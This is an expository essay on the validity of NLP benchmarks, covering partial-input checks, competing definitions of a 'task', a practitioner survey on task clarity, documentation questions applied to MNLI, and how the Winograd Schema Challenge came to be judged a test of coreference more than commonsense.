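Two other studies suggest why models can do this. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models given only the text correctly answered 66.7% of the items in AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams. It attributes such results partly to wording that gives the answer away and partly to knowledge the models already have. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) distinguishes these causes by training a model on the text of some test questions and checking whether this helps on the others, still without images. Accuracy rose by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, whose questions follow templates, so the questions contained patterns that a model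 could learn. Training helped little on MMMU, whose questions require a lot of knowledge, yet OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. Designers can repair the first kind of benchmark by editing out the patterns. For the second, they would need questions whose answers a well-informed reader could not guess from the text alone.

A benchmark can also pass the check. On the 522 tasks of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model scored 53.6% with the images and 6.6% without them, and it solved only 4 tasks on all three attempts without images. This shows that the images matter, but other evidence is needed to show that the tasks measure "intuitive visual reasoning", as the title says.

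The same check works for text, and Huang and colleagues applied it to their own benchmark by training BERT on incomplete items.

| What BERT received | Accuracy on Cosmos QA |
|---|---|
| Passage, question and options | 67.1% |
| Passage and options | 64.5% |
| Question and options | 55.9% |
| Options only | 40.3% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 25% |

Without the passage, BERT kept nearly three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. This is a poor result for a test of reading comprehension. It occurred even though Huang and colleagues had replaced the correct option with "None of the above" where human checkers doubted that a question needed the passage or common sense.

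If a model can answer Cosmos QA questions without the passage, that undermines the claim that the benchmark tests reading comprehension, but mostly not the claim that it tests commonsense. One question asks for a possible reason why the writer needed someone to dress him every morning. The correct option is that he has a physical disability, and the others are that he dislikes the effort and that he is bad at doing his own hair. Someone with ordinary knowledge of life could choose correctly without reading the story. Anyone who runs such a check therefore has to decide first which skill is in question.

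### A skill shown in a format

For Bowman and Dahl, a task combines a skill with a format, while the domain, dataset and metric belong to the benchmark. In their example, the task is multiple-choice reading-comprehension question answering, which Cosmos QA is meant to test in one domain, English personal narratives.

When a task is defined by a skill, the link between task and skill holds by definition, but the link between benchmark and task can still fail. Bowman and Dahl set three minimum conditions for a valid benchmark. Its data should cover the full range of language used in the domain, it should plausibly test all the language-related behaviors that the task calls for, and it should have few enough accidental clues that no system can come near human scores without those behaviors. Cosmos QA does not clearly meet the last condition, because BERT scores 55.9% without seeing the passage,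 though this is far below the human score of 94%.

They then say that if one system clearly does better than another on a valid benchmark, it should also do better, by about as much, on any other valid and reasonable data that test the same task in the same domain. They include "reasonable" because someone could always build a test from an imperfect model's own mistakes, and the model would score zero on it.

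The criterion explains their objection to adversarial filtering, in which designers keep only the items that an existing model gets wrong. A new model can then do well just by making different mistakes from the old one, an advantage it would lose on ordinary data for the same task.

For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues rebuilt the SQuAD test set from new Wikipedia articles, following the original procedure almost exactly, and ran over 100 existing models on it. They did the same with New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews.

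| Source of the new passages | Average change in F1, models | Average change in F1, people |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | −3.8 | −0.1 |
| Reddit | −14.0 | −2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | −17.4 | −3.0 |

On the new Wikipedia passages, scores differed from the originals by only 1.5 points on average. Each point a model had gained on the old test corresponded to 0.92 points on the new one, so the gains carried over, as the criterion requires. Scores fell on the other sources, but the gains still carried over, at 1.02 to 1.36 points for each original point. The drop in scores supports Bowman and Dahl's decision to restrict the criterion to one domain, at least when the level of the scores matters. A system's SQuAD score is a poor guide to how well it will read product reviews, but a system that scores higher on SQuAD will probably also read reviews better than one that scores lower.

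This doesn't show that SQuAD is valid in Bowman and Dahl's sense. Miller and colleagues collected their new questions the same way as the originals, so any clues that method left for models are probably in the new test too. Bowman and Dahl say SQuAD's collection method tends to produce easy, repetitive items. A stricter check would need a dataset for the same task, collected in a different way.

The criterion would make such a trial circular, because it counts only *valid* data. If a gain on one benchmark fails to appear on another, either benchmark may be invalid, and the criterion gives no way to determine which. Bowman and Dahl accept that nobody can prove a benchmark valid, and conclude that researchers can only bring benchmark and task as close together as possible.

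### Four benchmarks sorted three ways

Four benchmarks show how much the choice of definition matters. The first two, SQuAD and Cosmos QA, both supply a passage but differ in format.

The third, CommonsenseQA, by Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), has no passage. Workers saw a concept such as "river" and three related ones, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", and wrote a question that only one of the three would answer. For example, "bridge" is the answer to a question about where to stand on a river to see water falling and stay dry. Each question also has two more wrong options, for a total of five options.

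The last is *WinoGrande* (2019), a large multiple-choice set in the style of the Winograd Schema Challenge. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "Ann lent Beth an umbrella because she had two", "she" is Ann, but if "two" becomes "none", "she" is Beth. WinoGrande replaces the pronoun with a blank and offers the two names as options.

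| Sorted by | Tasks | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 2 | Multiple choice: Cosmos QA, CommonsenseQA, WinoGrande. Span extraction: SQuAD |
| Main skill | 2 | Reading comprehension: Cosmos QA, SQuAD. Commonsense reasoning: CommonsenseQA, WinoGrande |
| Both | 3 | Multiple-choice reading comprehension: Cosmos QA. Reading comprehension by span extraction: SQuAD. Multiple-choice commonsense reasoning: CommonsenseQA, WinoGrande |

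Sorting SQuAD, CommonsenseQA and Cosmos QA by format gives two tasks, with Cosmos QA and CommonsenseQA grouped together. Sorting them by skill also gives two, but groups Cosmos QA with SQuAD. Sorting by both, as Bowman and Dahl do, makes Cosmos QA a separate task.

The skill labels in the table are disputable. Huang and colleagues present Cosmos QA as a test of both reading comprehension and commonsense, and more than 83% of its correct answers are not stated in the passage, whereas every SQuAD answer is. When Rajpurkar and colleagues labeled 192 SQuAD questions by hand, they found that 9.1% needed world knowledge to match the wording of the question to the text. If commonsense is the main skill in Cosmos QA, it belongs with CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande. Grouping by skill then gives the same groups as grouping by format, and sorting by both gives two tasks instead of three.

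The commonsense label on CommonsenseQA is no more reliable. Huang and colleagues list all of its questions as needing commonsense, but *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (2024) classified the knowledge behind 100 of them and estimated that 27% of the dataset's questions, give or take 9 points, don't. The estimate for the dataset's successor, CommonsenseQA 2.0, was 56%. The CommonsenseQA questions that do need commonsense mostly draw on a different kind from those in Cosmos QA. Talmor and colleagues found that 41% of a sample of CommonsenseQA questions depended on knowing where things are found, while Cosmos QA questions are largely about causes, motives and reactions.

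WinoGrande could also be classified under a different skill. Talmor and colleagues describe the original Winograd challenge both as a benchmark that targets common sense and as a set of coreference problems. If the main skill WinoGrande tests is coreference and the other labels in the table stay the same, the four benchmarks represent four tasks. The same definition therefore gives two, three or four tasks, depending on judgments about skills on which reasonable people differ.

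### When two benchmarks test the same task

Schlangen's definition avoids this instability because the skill is not part of the task. People can disagree about whether Cosmos QA tests reading or commonsense, but the mapping from a passage, a question and four options to the right option stays the same. The codebook for Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks separates task from skill in much the same way. Reviewers recorded how a paper defined its task and, separately, whether there was reason to believe the task could measure the intended phenomenon.

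Schlangen's definition is also unstable, because the number of tasks depends on how detailed the descriptions are, and the definition does not determine how detailed they should be. "Answer the question" covers SQuAD, Cosmos QA and CommonsenseQA, and WinoGrande too if filling a blank counts as answering. Descriptions that mention passages, spans and the number of options would give four tasks. Schlangen acknowledges in the 2019 paper that his definition covers most if not all of natural language processing. Even small changes of wording raise the question of how many tasks there are. *WinoWhat* (2025) contrasts the original Winograd items, which contain a pronoun, with WinoGrande's blanks. Bowman and Dahl could count the two as one task, since the skill and the multiple-choice format are the same. "Decide whom the pronoun refers to" and "fill in the blank" are different descriptions, though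 a more general one would cover both.

The definitions also treat domain differently. Schlangen uses giraffe captions as an example of a narrower task than image captioning. For Bowman and Dahl, domain belongs to the benchmark, so the giraffe dataset could be a valid benchmark for captioning in a very small domain. They also wouldn't call SQuAD-style questions about Amazon reviews a new task. Because their definition leaves domain out of the task's name, someone who reads that a system "does reading comprehension" still needs to find out what kind of text it read.

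Changing the form of the answer creates a new task under both definitions. For example, Huang and colleagues also had a model write its own answers to Cosmos QA questions instead of choosing among options. The output became free text, which changed both the input-output mapping and the format. The two versions would count as one task only if tasks were defined by skill alone.

Both definitions have weaknesses. A function gives one output for each input, but a text has many good summaries, and Schlangen concedes that summarization is better modeled as a mapping from a text to a set of summaries. His argument from tasks to language competence also needs an account of how that competence divides into capabilities, and he writes that none exists. Subramonian and colleagues object that the capabilities need not come from a theory of language. A researcher may start with an application and work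 out what its users need, such as the ability to handle many genres of text. They also object that both definitions assume people understand tasks in the same way.

Bowman and Dahl see the main difficulty as deciding what to conclude when a system does well on one benchmark and badly on another meant to test the same skill. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports a case in which models that had performed strongly on established reasoning and language benchmarks struggled with problems in invented languages. The paper considers two explanations. The new problems may test an ability that falls outside "reasoning" as the older benchmarks measure it, in which case there are two tasks and no conflict. Or the older benchmarks may not really require the ability they are named for. The paper favors the second explanation, arguing that much of what people call reasoning requires the ability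 to abstract over meaning. Someone with a narrower idea of reasoning could accept every score in the paper and choose the first.

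## How far NLP practitioners agree on what their tasks are

Subramonian and colleagues base their objection to both definitions on a broader argument that researchers often use one name for different things, so a dispute about a benchmark can be a dispute about the task in its name.

The word "task" itself has two senses, format and skill, and the wording for each comes from a different paper. Gardner and colleagues called a format "a way of posing a particular problem to a machine", and Bowman and Dahl wrote of "a language-related skill or competency that we want a model to demonstrate". The survey script in *It Takes Two to Tango* credits both phrases correctly, but an appendix to the paper swaps the credits. Readers who follow the appendix will look for a definition of skill in the paper by Gardner and colleagues, who instead contrast a format with a "phenomenon".

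### Disputes about the task and disputes about the test

Subramonian and colleagues distinguish disagreement about what a task is (*conceptualization*) from disagreement about whether a particular format, dataset and metric measure it well (*operationalization*). For example, two researchers might reject the same translation benchmark for different reasons. One thinks a translator should match the politeness of the original, which the benchmark's reference translations ignore. The other shares the makers' idea of translation but has found mistakes in the references. Correcting the mistakes would satisfy only the second researcher.

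Researchers may have conceptual disagreements about which skills a task involves or which outputs are correct. For example, a French translation of "my cousin" must be masculine or feminine, but the English sentence may not show which. Even researchers who agree on the output may disagree about which ways of reaching it are acceptable. Some expect a reading comprehension system to use word order and work out what the pronouns refer to. A system that gives the same answers by using accidental clues in the wording gets the same score, but many researchers would say it has not done the task.

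A task may also depend on what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept, such as justice. People generally understand why such a concept matters but keep disagreeing about what it looks like. Subramonian and colleagues classify "language understanding" and "sentiment" as essentially contested. A sentiment benchmark with one correct label per review assumes that most readers would interpret the same words the same way, which is doubtful for a review that reads "Well, it was certainly a film."

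Subramonian and colleagues concede that disagreements about what a task is are hard to tell apart from disagreements about how to test it. Benchmark papers often describe the task incompletely or ambiguously, so an outsider has to guess from the stated goals what the makers had in mind. And if every researcher understands every task slightly differently, no dispute is purely about the test. Subramonian and colleagues reply that some variation in how people understand a task is acceptable, but they give no rule for how much.

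### Inference, question answering and summarization

SNLI, the Stanford corpus for natural language inference, consists of sentence pairs based on image captions. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, complained that captions describe concrete scenes in short, simple sentences, so SNLI rarely includes statements about time, belief or possibility. They also thought SNLI was too easy, since the best models were within a few points of human accuracy. They therefore built MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including telephone calls, travel guides, government documents and fiction.

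Subramonian and colleagues interpret this as a different idea of the task, one in which a system must handle many genres. A milder interpretation, that the team had the same task in mind but had come to see SNLI as a poor sample of it, fits at least as well. Williams and colleagues kept SNLI's three labels and nearly the same collection method, and they suggested that users could add SNLI to MNLI as one more genre, "captions". Bowman, who worked on MNLI, had also led the work on SNLI. All five annotators gave the same label to 58.2% of the checked pairs in MNLI, against 58.3% in SNLI.

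ESIM, one of the best inference models of the time, was trained on five of the MNLI genres and scored 72.3% on new pairs from those genres and 72.1% on the other five. It scored only 60.7% on SNLI, which is built from image captions, though a copy trained on SNLI reached 86.7%. The model thus transferred much worse to SNLI than to the MNLI genres it hadn't seen. Captions may be unusual text, or SNLI's annotators may have understood a label such as "contradiction" differently, which would mean the two datasets embodied different ideas of the task, but the scores aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

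SQuAD is a better example of people changing their idea of a task. Subramonian and colleagues say that it "arguably" moved researchers' notion of question answering from open-ended retrieval towards questions about a given passage. In the annual evaluations at the Text REtrieval Conference, for example, systems had to search for their answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues discussed open-domain question answering separately from reading comprehension, but put "Question Answering" in SQuAD's name. If the meaning of the term shifted, it was probably because of how other researchers used the benchmark.

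Subramonian and colleagues offer no before-and-after evidence of the shift, but their survey's definition of question answering may reflect it. In that definition, a model answers questions "given some knowledge source" such as a passage, an image or a knowledge base, and there is no mention of searching for the source. Researchers used to this sense of the term might object that a benchmark requiring search tests two things at once, while someone who worked on the earlier evaluations might think SQuAD leaves out half the task.

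The summarization example is weaker. Subramonian and colleagues listed novel language as a skill for XSum and outside knowledge for CNN/Daily Mail, but the CNN/Daily Mail entry is based on one phrase. *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond* (Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) describes an abstractive summary as "potentially using vocabulary unseen in the source document". That phrase is about wording and describes much the same skill as "novel language". The XSum paper, *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018), includes an example that seems to require a little outside knowledge. The abridged article places a beach south-west of Lisbon, and the summary places it in Portugal.

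Both teams wanted abstractive summaries, and Narayan and colleagues mainly objected to the data. In the CNN and Daily Mail reference summaries, 17% of the words did not appear in the article, compared with 36% in XSum. They also found that copying the opening of the article scored 40.7 on Daily Mail and 16.3 on XSum by ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the reference summary. A benchmark on which copying does well is a weak test of rewording, so in the taxonomy's terms this is mostly a dispute about operationalization. The tasks also differ conceptually, because an XSum summary must be a single sentence that answers "What is the article about?" Narayan and colleagues present this as a new task, "extreme summarization".

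### What the survey found

Subramonian and colleagues surveyed 46 people with experience of NLP, recruited through Twitter, Slack groups, mailing lists and a technology company. Respondents could report more than one role. Of the 46, 32 were academic researchers, 10 were industry researchers, 7 were other industry practitioners and 6 worked on deployed systems.

The survey covered eight tasks: sentiment analysis, natural language inference, question answering, summarization, machine translation, coreference resolution, named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organizations) and dependency parsing (marking which words in a sentence modify which). Respondents rated each task they knew from 1 to 6 on how well defined it was, how well its common formats captured the underlying skill, how good its datasets and metrics were, and how close current models had come to learning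 the skill. On the first question, a 6 meant the NLP community understood the task's objective clearly and consistently, and a 1 meant people understood it in different ways.

No task received a 6 from every respondent. Respondents saw coreference resolution and machine translation as more clearly defined than natural language inference and sentiment analysis, which received individual ratings from 2 to 6.

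Tasks that seemed clearer also tended to receive higher ratings for their formats, datasets and metrics. This is consistent with people rejecting some benchmarks because they have a different idea of the task. But the same people gave both ratings, and Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that respondents' impressions of a task may have influenced their views of its benchmarks.

The link was weak for metrics, and the clearest exception to it was machine translation, along with summarization. Respondents thought translation was well defined but its metrics were poor. BLEU, the standard automatic metric, compares a system's wording with a reference translation, so people can agree on what a good translation is and still distrust the score. For example, if the reference is "The meeting was put off until Friday" and a system writes "They postponed the meeting to Friday", the two share only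 three words, although the translation is fine.

There are reasons to be careful with these results. The respondents chose to take part, and Subramonian and colleagues think that English speakers, probably from the United States, were overrepresented. Few ratings fell below 4, so "less clearly defined" mostly means a middling score rather than an unclear task. The team also picked the eight tasks partly because it expected their clarity to differ, so some spread is unsurprising.

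The survey's wording may also have affected the ratings. Respondents read a short definition of each task before rating it. The definition of coreference resolution was specific: finding the expressions that refer to the same entity. Natural language inference was defined as deciding whether two sentences satisfy "a certain semantic relationship", with textual entailment as an example, which a respondent could reasonably rate as unclear.

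The survey's most serious limit is that it uses ratings of clarity in place of definitions. Subramonian and colleagues did not collect respondents' own definitions because they saw no feasible way to compare them quantitatively, so the survey measures whether people think the field agrees. Their impression can be misleading. Respondents rated coreference resolution as one of the clearer tasks, yet Recasens, Hovy and Martí, whom Subramonian and colleagues quote, wrote in 2010 that "identity is never adequately defined" in it. A report might say that a newspaper dismissed its editor and then that the paper sold out by noon. "A newspaper" refers to a company and "the paper" to copies, so annotators could reasonably differ over whether they are one entity. Perhaps coreference seems clear because people seldom have to decide such cases.

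In a later and larger survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked researchers about their criteria for intelligence. They received complete responses from 303 researchers in NLP, machine learning, linguistics and other fields. The respondents agreed most on generalization, adaptability and reasoning as criteria, and 29% considered current NLP systems intelligent. Only 16.2% saw developing intelligent systems as a research goal, and they were more likely than the others to call current systems intelligent. Asking in the same way about the criteria for coreference or inference would test the claim of conceptual disagreement much more directly than ratings of clarity can.

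### The documentation questions, applied to MNLI

Subramonian and colleagues want benchmark makers to answer a set of questions before, during and after construction, and to publish the answers. They have not tested whether this helps. Williams and colleagues wrote their paper six years before the questions existed, so they are not to blame for the gaps below. Their paper is detailed enough to show what answering the questions can reveal.

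*Which skills does the task involve, and how do they differ from those in other benchmarks for it?* Williams and colleagues answer this well, but they leave world knowledge off their list of skills. They say a model has to handle quantities, coreference, tense, belief, possibility and ambiguity, several of which are rare in SNLI. They describe the main difficulty as representing what sentences mean. However, they also instructed crowdworkers to use their knowledge of the world. One pair in the dataset has the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis that the speaker enjoys cheese too much to give up dairy. Three of the four annotators shown chose "neutral" and one chose "entailment". To judge the pair, a reader needs to know that lacto-vegetarians eat dairy products.

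*How might people contest the correct answers?* Five people labeled each test pair, and the majority label counted as correct. Where no label had three votes, Williams and colleagues excluded the pair from standard evaluations, which affected 1.8% of the checked pairs. This deals with disagreement but does not explain it. Subramonian and colleagues found a pair in which both sentences are questions, "Isn't a woman's body her most personal property?" and "Isn't a woman's body sacred property?" Three people chose entailment and two chose neutral, so the official answer is entailment. It is unclear whether one question can entail another. The dataset's makers hold that a question entails its possible answers, but Subramonian and colleagues note that this rule does not appear in the paper. The makers would probably have written the rule down if a form had asked them how people might contest the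 correct answers.

Williams and colleagues checked their dataset for one kind of shortcut. Only 0.9% of their second sentences could be made by deleting words from the first, compared with 2.5% in SNLI. Other researchers later worried about a different shortcut, accidental clues in the sentences that crowdworkers write. Depending on how one defines the task, a model that uses such clues has either done inference badly or not done it at all, so researchers need to record which methods they consider unacceptable before the scores come in.

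*Who took part, and is the name too broad?* The team had no demographic information about its 387 annotators. The word "multi-genre" is accurate, but the claim that the ten genres roughly represent the full range of American English is easier to dispute, because Williams and colleagues avoided genres too difficult for untrained annotators and included fiction by Agatha Christie, who was English. Makers answering the questions are asked to define contested terms such as "sentence understanding", which appears in the paper's title.

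If a model did exceptionally well, the safest conclusion would be that it labels pairs of mostly American English sentences as a majority of crowdworkers would. An individual annotator's label matched the majority label 88.7% of the time, so a model above that figure would predict the majority better than a typical annotator. This would not show that the model understands sentences better than people do, and, given ESIM's result on SNLI, the field could not assume that the ability carries over to other inference data.

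### Whether benchmark papers now state what they measure

Bean and colleagues reviewed conference papers up to 2024 and found that 78.2% defined what they measured. They judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, which leaves about 41% of all the papers with a widely accepted definition. They give harmlessness as an example of a term that has no widely accepted definition.

Drawing on the same review, *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) stresses that more than half of the benchmarks rest on contested definitions or none, and concludes that the lack of evidence for construct validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless". But a contested definition is much better than no definition. An author who spells out a disputable idea of harmlessness has told readers what the score means, as Subramonian and colleagues ask. It is also somewhat uncertain which definitions count as contested. When two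 reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged .524 across all the questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a generally valid benchmark with a clear scope. But its makers wrote that the difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and their definition leaves out how much each contributes. Bean and colleagues recommend finding this out, for instance by rating every problem for both. Without that, two researchers could accept the definition and still disagree about whether a wrong answer shows poor reading or poor reasoning.

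The newest evidence comes from coding benchmarks. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) examined the nine benchmarks in the published evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They found an explicit statement of the construct, meaning what the benchmark is supposed to measure, for only two, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual. For six others, one team member inferred the construct from the problem descriptions. The blog post that introduced the ninth, FrontierSWE, contained too little information to infer one.

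This does not show that documentation has got worse since 2024, because Bean and colleagues counted definitions in hundreds of conference papers, whereas Berndt and colleagues looked for a named construct in nine sources, two of them blog posts. Still, a benchmark's label can cover more than its tests do. The SWE-bench Pro paper describes capturing the "complexity and diversity of real-world software development", which Berndt and colleagues turned into the label "software development capability". In the benchmark, a system must change existing code to fit a description, and automated tests check the result. Software development also includes software design and reviewing colleagues' code, which the tests do not cover.

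Even a stated construct may be too broad to identify the skill. Berndt and colleagues label three of the benchmarks "software engineering capability", inferring the label in one case. DeepSWE requires long pieces of work from fairly short descriptions. SWE-bench Multilingual tests resolving reported issues in nine programming languages. SWE-Atlas combines answering questions about code, writing tests and reorganizing existing code. A researcher who thinks of software engineering mainly as fixing bugs would choose a different benchmark from one who thinks of it as maintaining a large system, yet both could cite their scores as "software engineering capability". Whether such scores rise and fall together is a statistical question of the kind that *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines for 56 benchmarks.

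Some recent proposals would make it routine to report the missing information. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) introduces cards that list what a benchmark does and does not capture. In one example, every case in a medical benchmark contains all the facts needed for an answer. The card records that real patients may leave facts out, and that they, not the model, make the final decision. This is close to what Subramonian and colleagues wanted, though the cards describe the gap between a test and its use more than disagreement about the task.

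A complete form does not guarantee a good benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) scores evaluation reports for completeness and warns that developers may present a high score as proof of quality, when it reflects only how much they documented. The same could happen with the questions in *It Takes Two to Tango*. A benchmark's makers could carefully define "reasoning" on the form and still fill the dataset with problems that mostly test vocabulary, though readers could at least compare the definition with the problems.

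## Does the Winograd Schema Challenge test commonsense or coreference?

Researchers still disagree about which skill the Winograd Schema Challenge tests. Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010 as a test of commonsense reasoning, but Wang and colleagues listed a version of it in SuperGLUE as coreference resolution.

### How a schema works

The name comes from Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis contains the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", readers take it to mean the demonstrators. Levesque proposed collecting many such pairs to test machines. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell the history partly at first hand in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, because Davis and his coauthor Leora Morgenstern had built the challenge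 with Levesque.

The best-known pair starts with the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," where "it" means the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. To work this out, a reader has to know that an object doesn't fit in a container when the object is too large or the container is too small.

Levesque set six conditions for a proper schema:

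1. The two sentences are identical except for one or two words.
2. Both contain the same two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. On a natural reading, the pronoun refers to a different noun phrase in each sentence.
4. Simple facts about which words can go together do not settle the answer. This rules out women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, or carcinogenic, since pills cannot be pregnant and women cannot be carcinogenic.
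5. Word association does not settle it either. This rules out a racecar that zoomed by a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.
6. Both sentences sound natural, and ideally a reader would not even notice the ambiguity.

The pairing defeats many shortcuts. A program that always picks the noun nearest before the pronoun would pick "suitcase" in both trophy sentences, so it would be right about "small" and wrong about "large". The organizers planned to draw one sentence at random from each pair, which gives this program an expected score of 50%, the same as guessing. Any other rule that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the subject, does no better. Pairing doesn't protect against clues in the changed word itself. "Fast" suggests the racecar and "slow" suggests the bus, so a program could get both sentences right by association,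 which is why Levesque needed a separate condition against it.

Levesque proposed the challenge as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Turing contests are hard to score and had sometimes been won by programs with no real intelligence, whereas a schema has one right answer, which people give about 95% of the time. The argument that the challenge tests common sense has two steps. First, people use their knowledge of the world to interpret these pronouns, because a schema's conditions remove most other clues. Second, a program that does as well as people must have that knowledge too. This assumes that a machine has no other way to find the answer.

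Davis could write only about three schemas an hour and had to abandon many promising ideas. One said that Tom's books are full of mistakes, then continued with either "Some of them are quite foolish" or "Some of them are quite worthless". It failed because people speak of foolish mistakes much more often than of foolish books. The standard collection has 285 sentences, and researchers usually report results on the first 273.

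### Why others call it coreference

Whatever knowledge a Winograd schema requires, the answer is always what a pronoun refers to, and finding that is part of coreference resolution. Rahman and Ng named their 2012 dataset, Definite Pronoun Resolution, after this task. It has 1,886 sentences in the style of Winograd schemas, written under looser conditions. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan et al., 2020) reports that Rahman and Ng's own system, which used clues such as Google queries, scored 73.05% on it. Peng and colleagues raised this to 76.41% in 2015. They also annotated 746 pronouns and names that the original dataset had ignored, which made it more like an ordinary coreference dataset.

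Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, describes research on Winograd-style tests as parallel to ordinary coreference evaluation. In ordinary evaluation, annotators mark which expressions corefer in existing texts such as news reports, whereas researchers write the sentences for Winograd-style tests themselves. According to Porada, the challenge is called a coreference task because it was originally used to test systems that supposedly could resolve pronouns.

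People who built the Winograd Schema Challenge support both labels, coreference and commonsense. In their 2022 history, Kocijan and colleagues answer the complaint that the challenge has no training set by saying that it exists to test programs whose builders think they have solved pronoun resolution. They also call pronoun resolution a surrogate for commonsense reasoning.

Interpreting a pronoun takes more than knowledge of the world. The 2022 history cites an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler, in which the demonstrators "were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence". Readers generally take "they" to mean the demonstrators, because the sentence is now about them, even though the facts are the same as in Winograd's sentence and the council is still more likely to fear violence. A system that relied only on which event was more plausible would wrongly choose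 the council.

Evidence also suggests that coreference training alone is not enough. In 2017, Liu and colleagues trained a system on OntoNotes, a large collection of news, conversations and web text with coreference annotations, and it scored 52.8% on the 273 Winograd sentences. Performance also depends heavily on knowledge. Using the same reasoning step in both runs, a program by Sharma (2019) solved 240 of the 285 sentences when a person supplied the analysis of each sentence and the relevant background facts, but only 120 when automatic tools supplied them.

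### Scoring the pairs together

For most of the decade, no system did well. At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on 60 pronoun problems taken from existing texts. Language models then raised accuracy on the 273 sentences to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. On the SuperGLUE version, accuracy rose from 64% to 89%, though Liu and colleagues (2020) traced part of that gain to changes in how researchers posed the items.

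In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked how much of this progress came from commonsense. They first replaced the usual scoring, which marked the two sentences of a pair separately even though pairing them was the main safeguard against shortcuts. Under *group scoring*, a model gets a point only if it answers both sentences correctly. Guessing each answer independently then scores 25% on average, down from 50%.

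They also removed text that a person would need to answer. In one version they deleted the two nouns from the sentence, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large", but still offered "the trophy" and "the brown suitcase" as options. In another they kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The table gives the results for RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019 that they trained on WinoGrande.

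| Test set | Text the model received | Each sentence scored separately | Both twins correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original challenge | Full sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| Original challenge | Nouns deleted | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| Original challenge | Pronoun part only | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| WinoGrande | Full sentence | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| WinoGrande | Nouns deleted | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| WinoGrande | Pronoun part only | 53.1% | 22.3% |
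| Guessing | | 50% | 25% |

Elazar and colleagues used 136 pairs from the original challenge, or 272 sentences. In the first row, the score of 89.7% means the model got 28 sentences wrong, and the group score of 79.4% means it failed 28 pairs, so each failed pair contains exactly one error. Since the two sentences in a pair have opposite answers, the model must have chosen the same noun in both. In about a fifth of the pairs, then, changing the decisive word did not change the model's choice, which the usual per-sentence accuracy does not show.

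The scores with text removed show that the original challenge contains clues its makers missed. Other researchers had already found 37 sentences that break the rule that word association must not give away the answer. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker must get "it" repaired. Association favors the roof, since people repair roofs much more often than trees. RoBERTa also got both trophy sentences right when given only the part with the pronoun. Elazar and colleagues suspect that it had memorized this widely quoted example from the web.

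These clues account for only part of the score. When Elazar and colleagues left out the 37 sentences, the group score for the pronoun part alone fell to 25.0%, but the score for full sentences fell only from 79.4% to 79.1%. The version with deleted nouns is also an imperfect control. Someone who reads "doesn't fit into because it is too large" and has to choose between a trophy and a suitcase can guess which was meant to go into the other. Some of the 60.7% may therefore reflect knowledge about trophies and suitcases.

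Elazar and colleagues think much of the remaining success came from training on WinoGrande's 40,000 examples. For instance, one Winograd sentence depends on knowing that steel is strong, and a WinoGrande training example mentions that a steel property is harder than a wooden one. A model could learn this about steel from that example without learning anything about styrofoam.

"Back to Square One" tested what models knew before fine-tuning by replacing the pronoun with the correct noun and hiding the decisive word. The model had to complete "the trophy is too ..." with "large" or "small". On WinoGrande, the best model got both twin sentences right 20.8% of the time, below the 25% expected by chance. On the original challenge it scored 57.6%, or 54.8% without the 37 sentences that can be solved by word association.

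"Back to Square One" (Elazar et al., 2021) concludes that the models perform at random. That is a fair description of the WinoGrande result, but the 54.8% score on the original challenge is more than twice the chance level. The paper discounts the original challenge because of its hidden clues, and it concedes that WinoGrande's sentences are less natural, which could also have lowered the scores. It is safer to conclude that models in 2021 had some of the necessary knowledge before they were trained on similar items and gained a good deal more from that training.

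### The makers' verdict and an early warning

By 2022 the makers of the Winograd Schema Challenge no longer believed it tested commonsense. Kocijan and colleagues had wanted a test that was easy for people, easy to score and adequate as a measure of commonsense reasoning, and they concluded that they had achieved only the first two goals. They traced the failure to their original assumption that because people use commonsense to resolve these pronouns, a machine would have to do the same.

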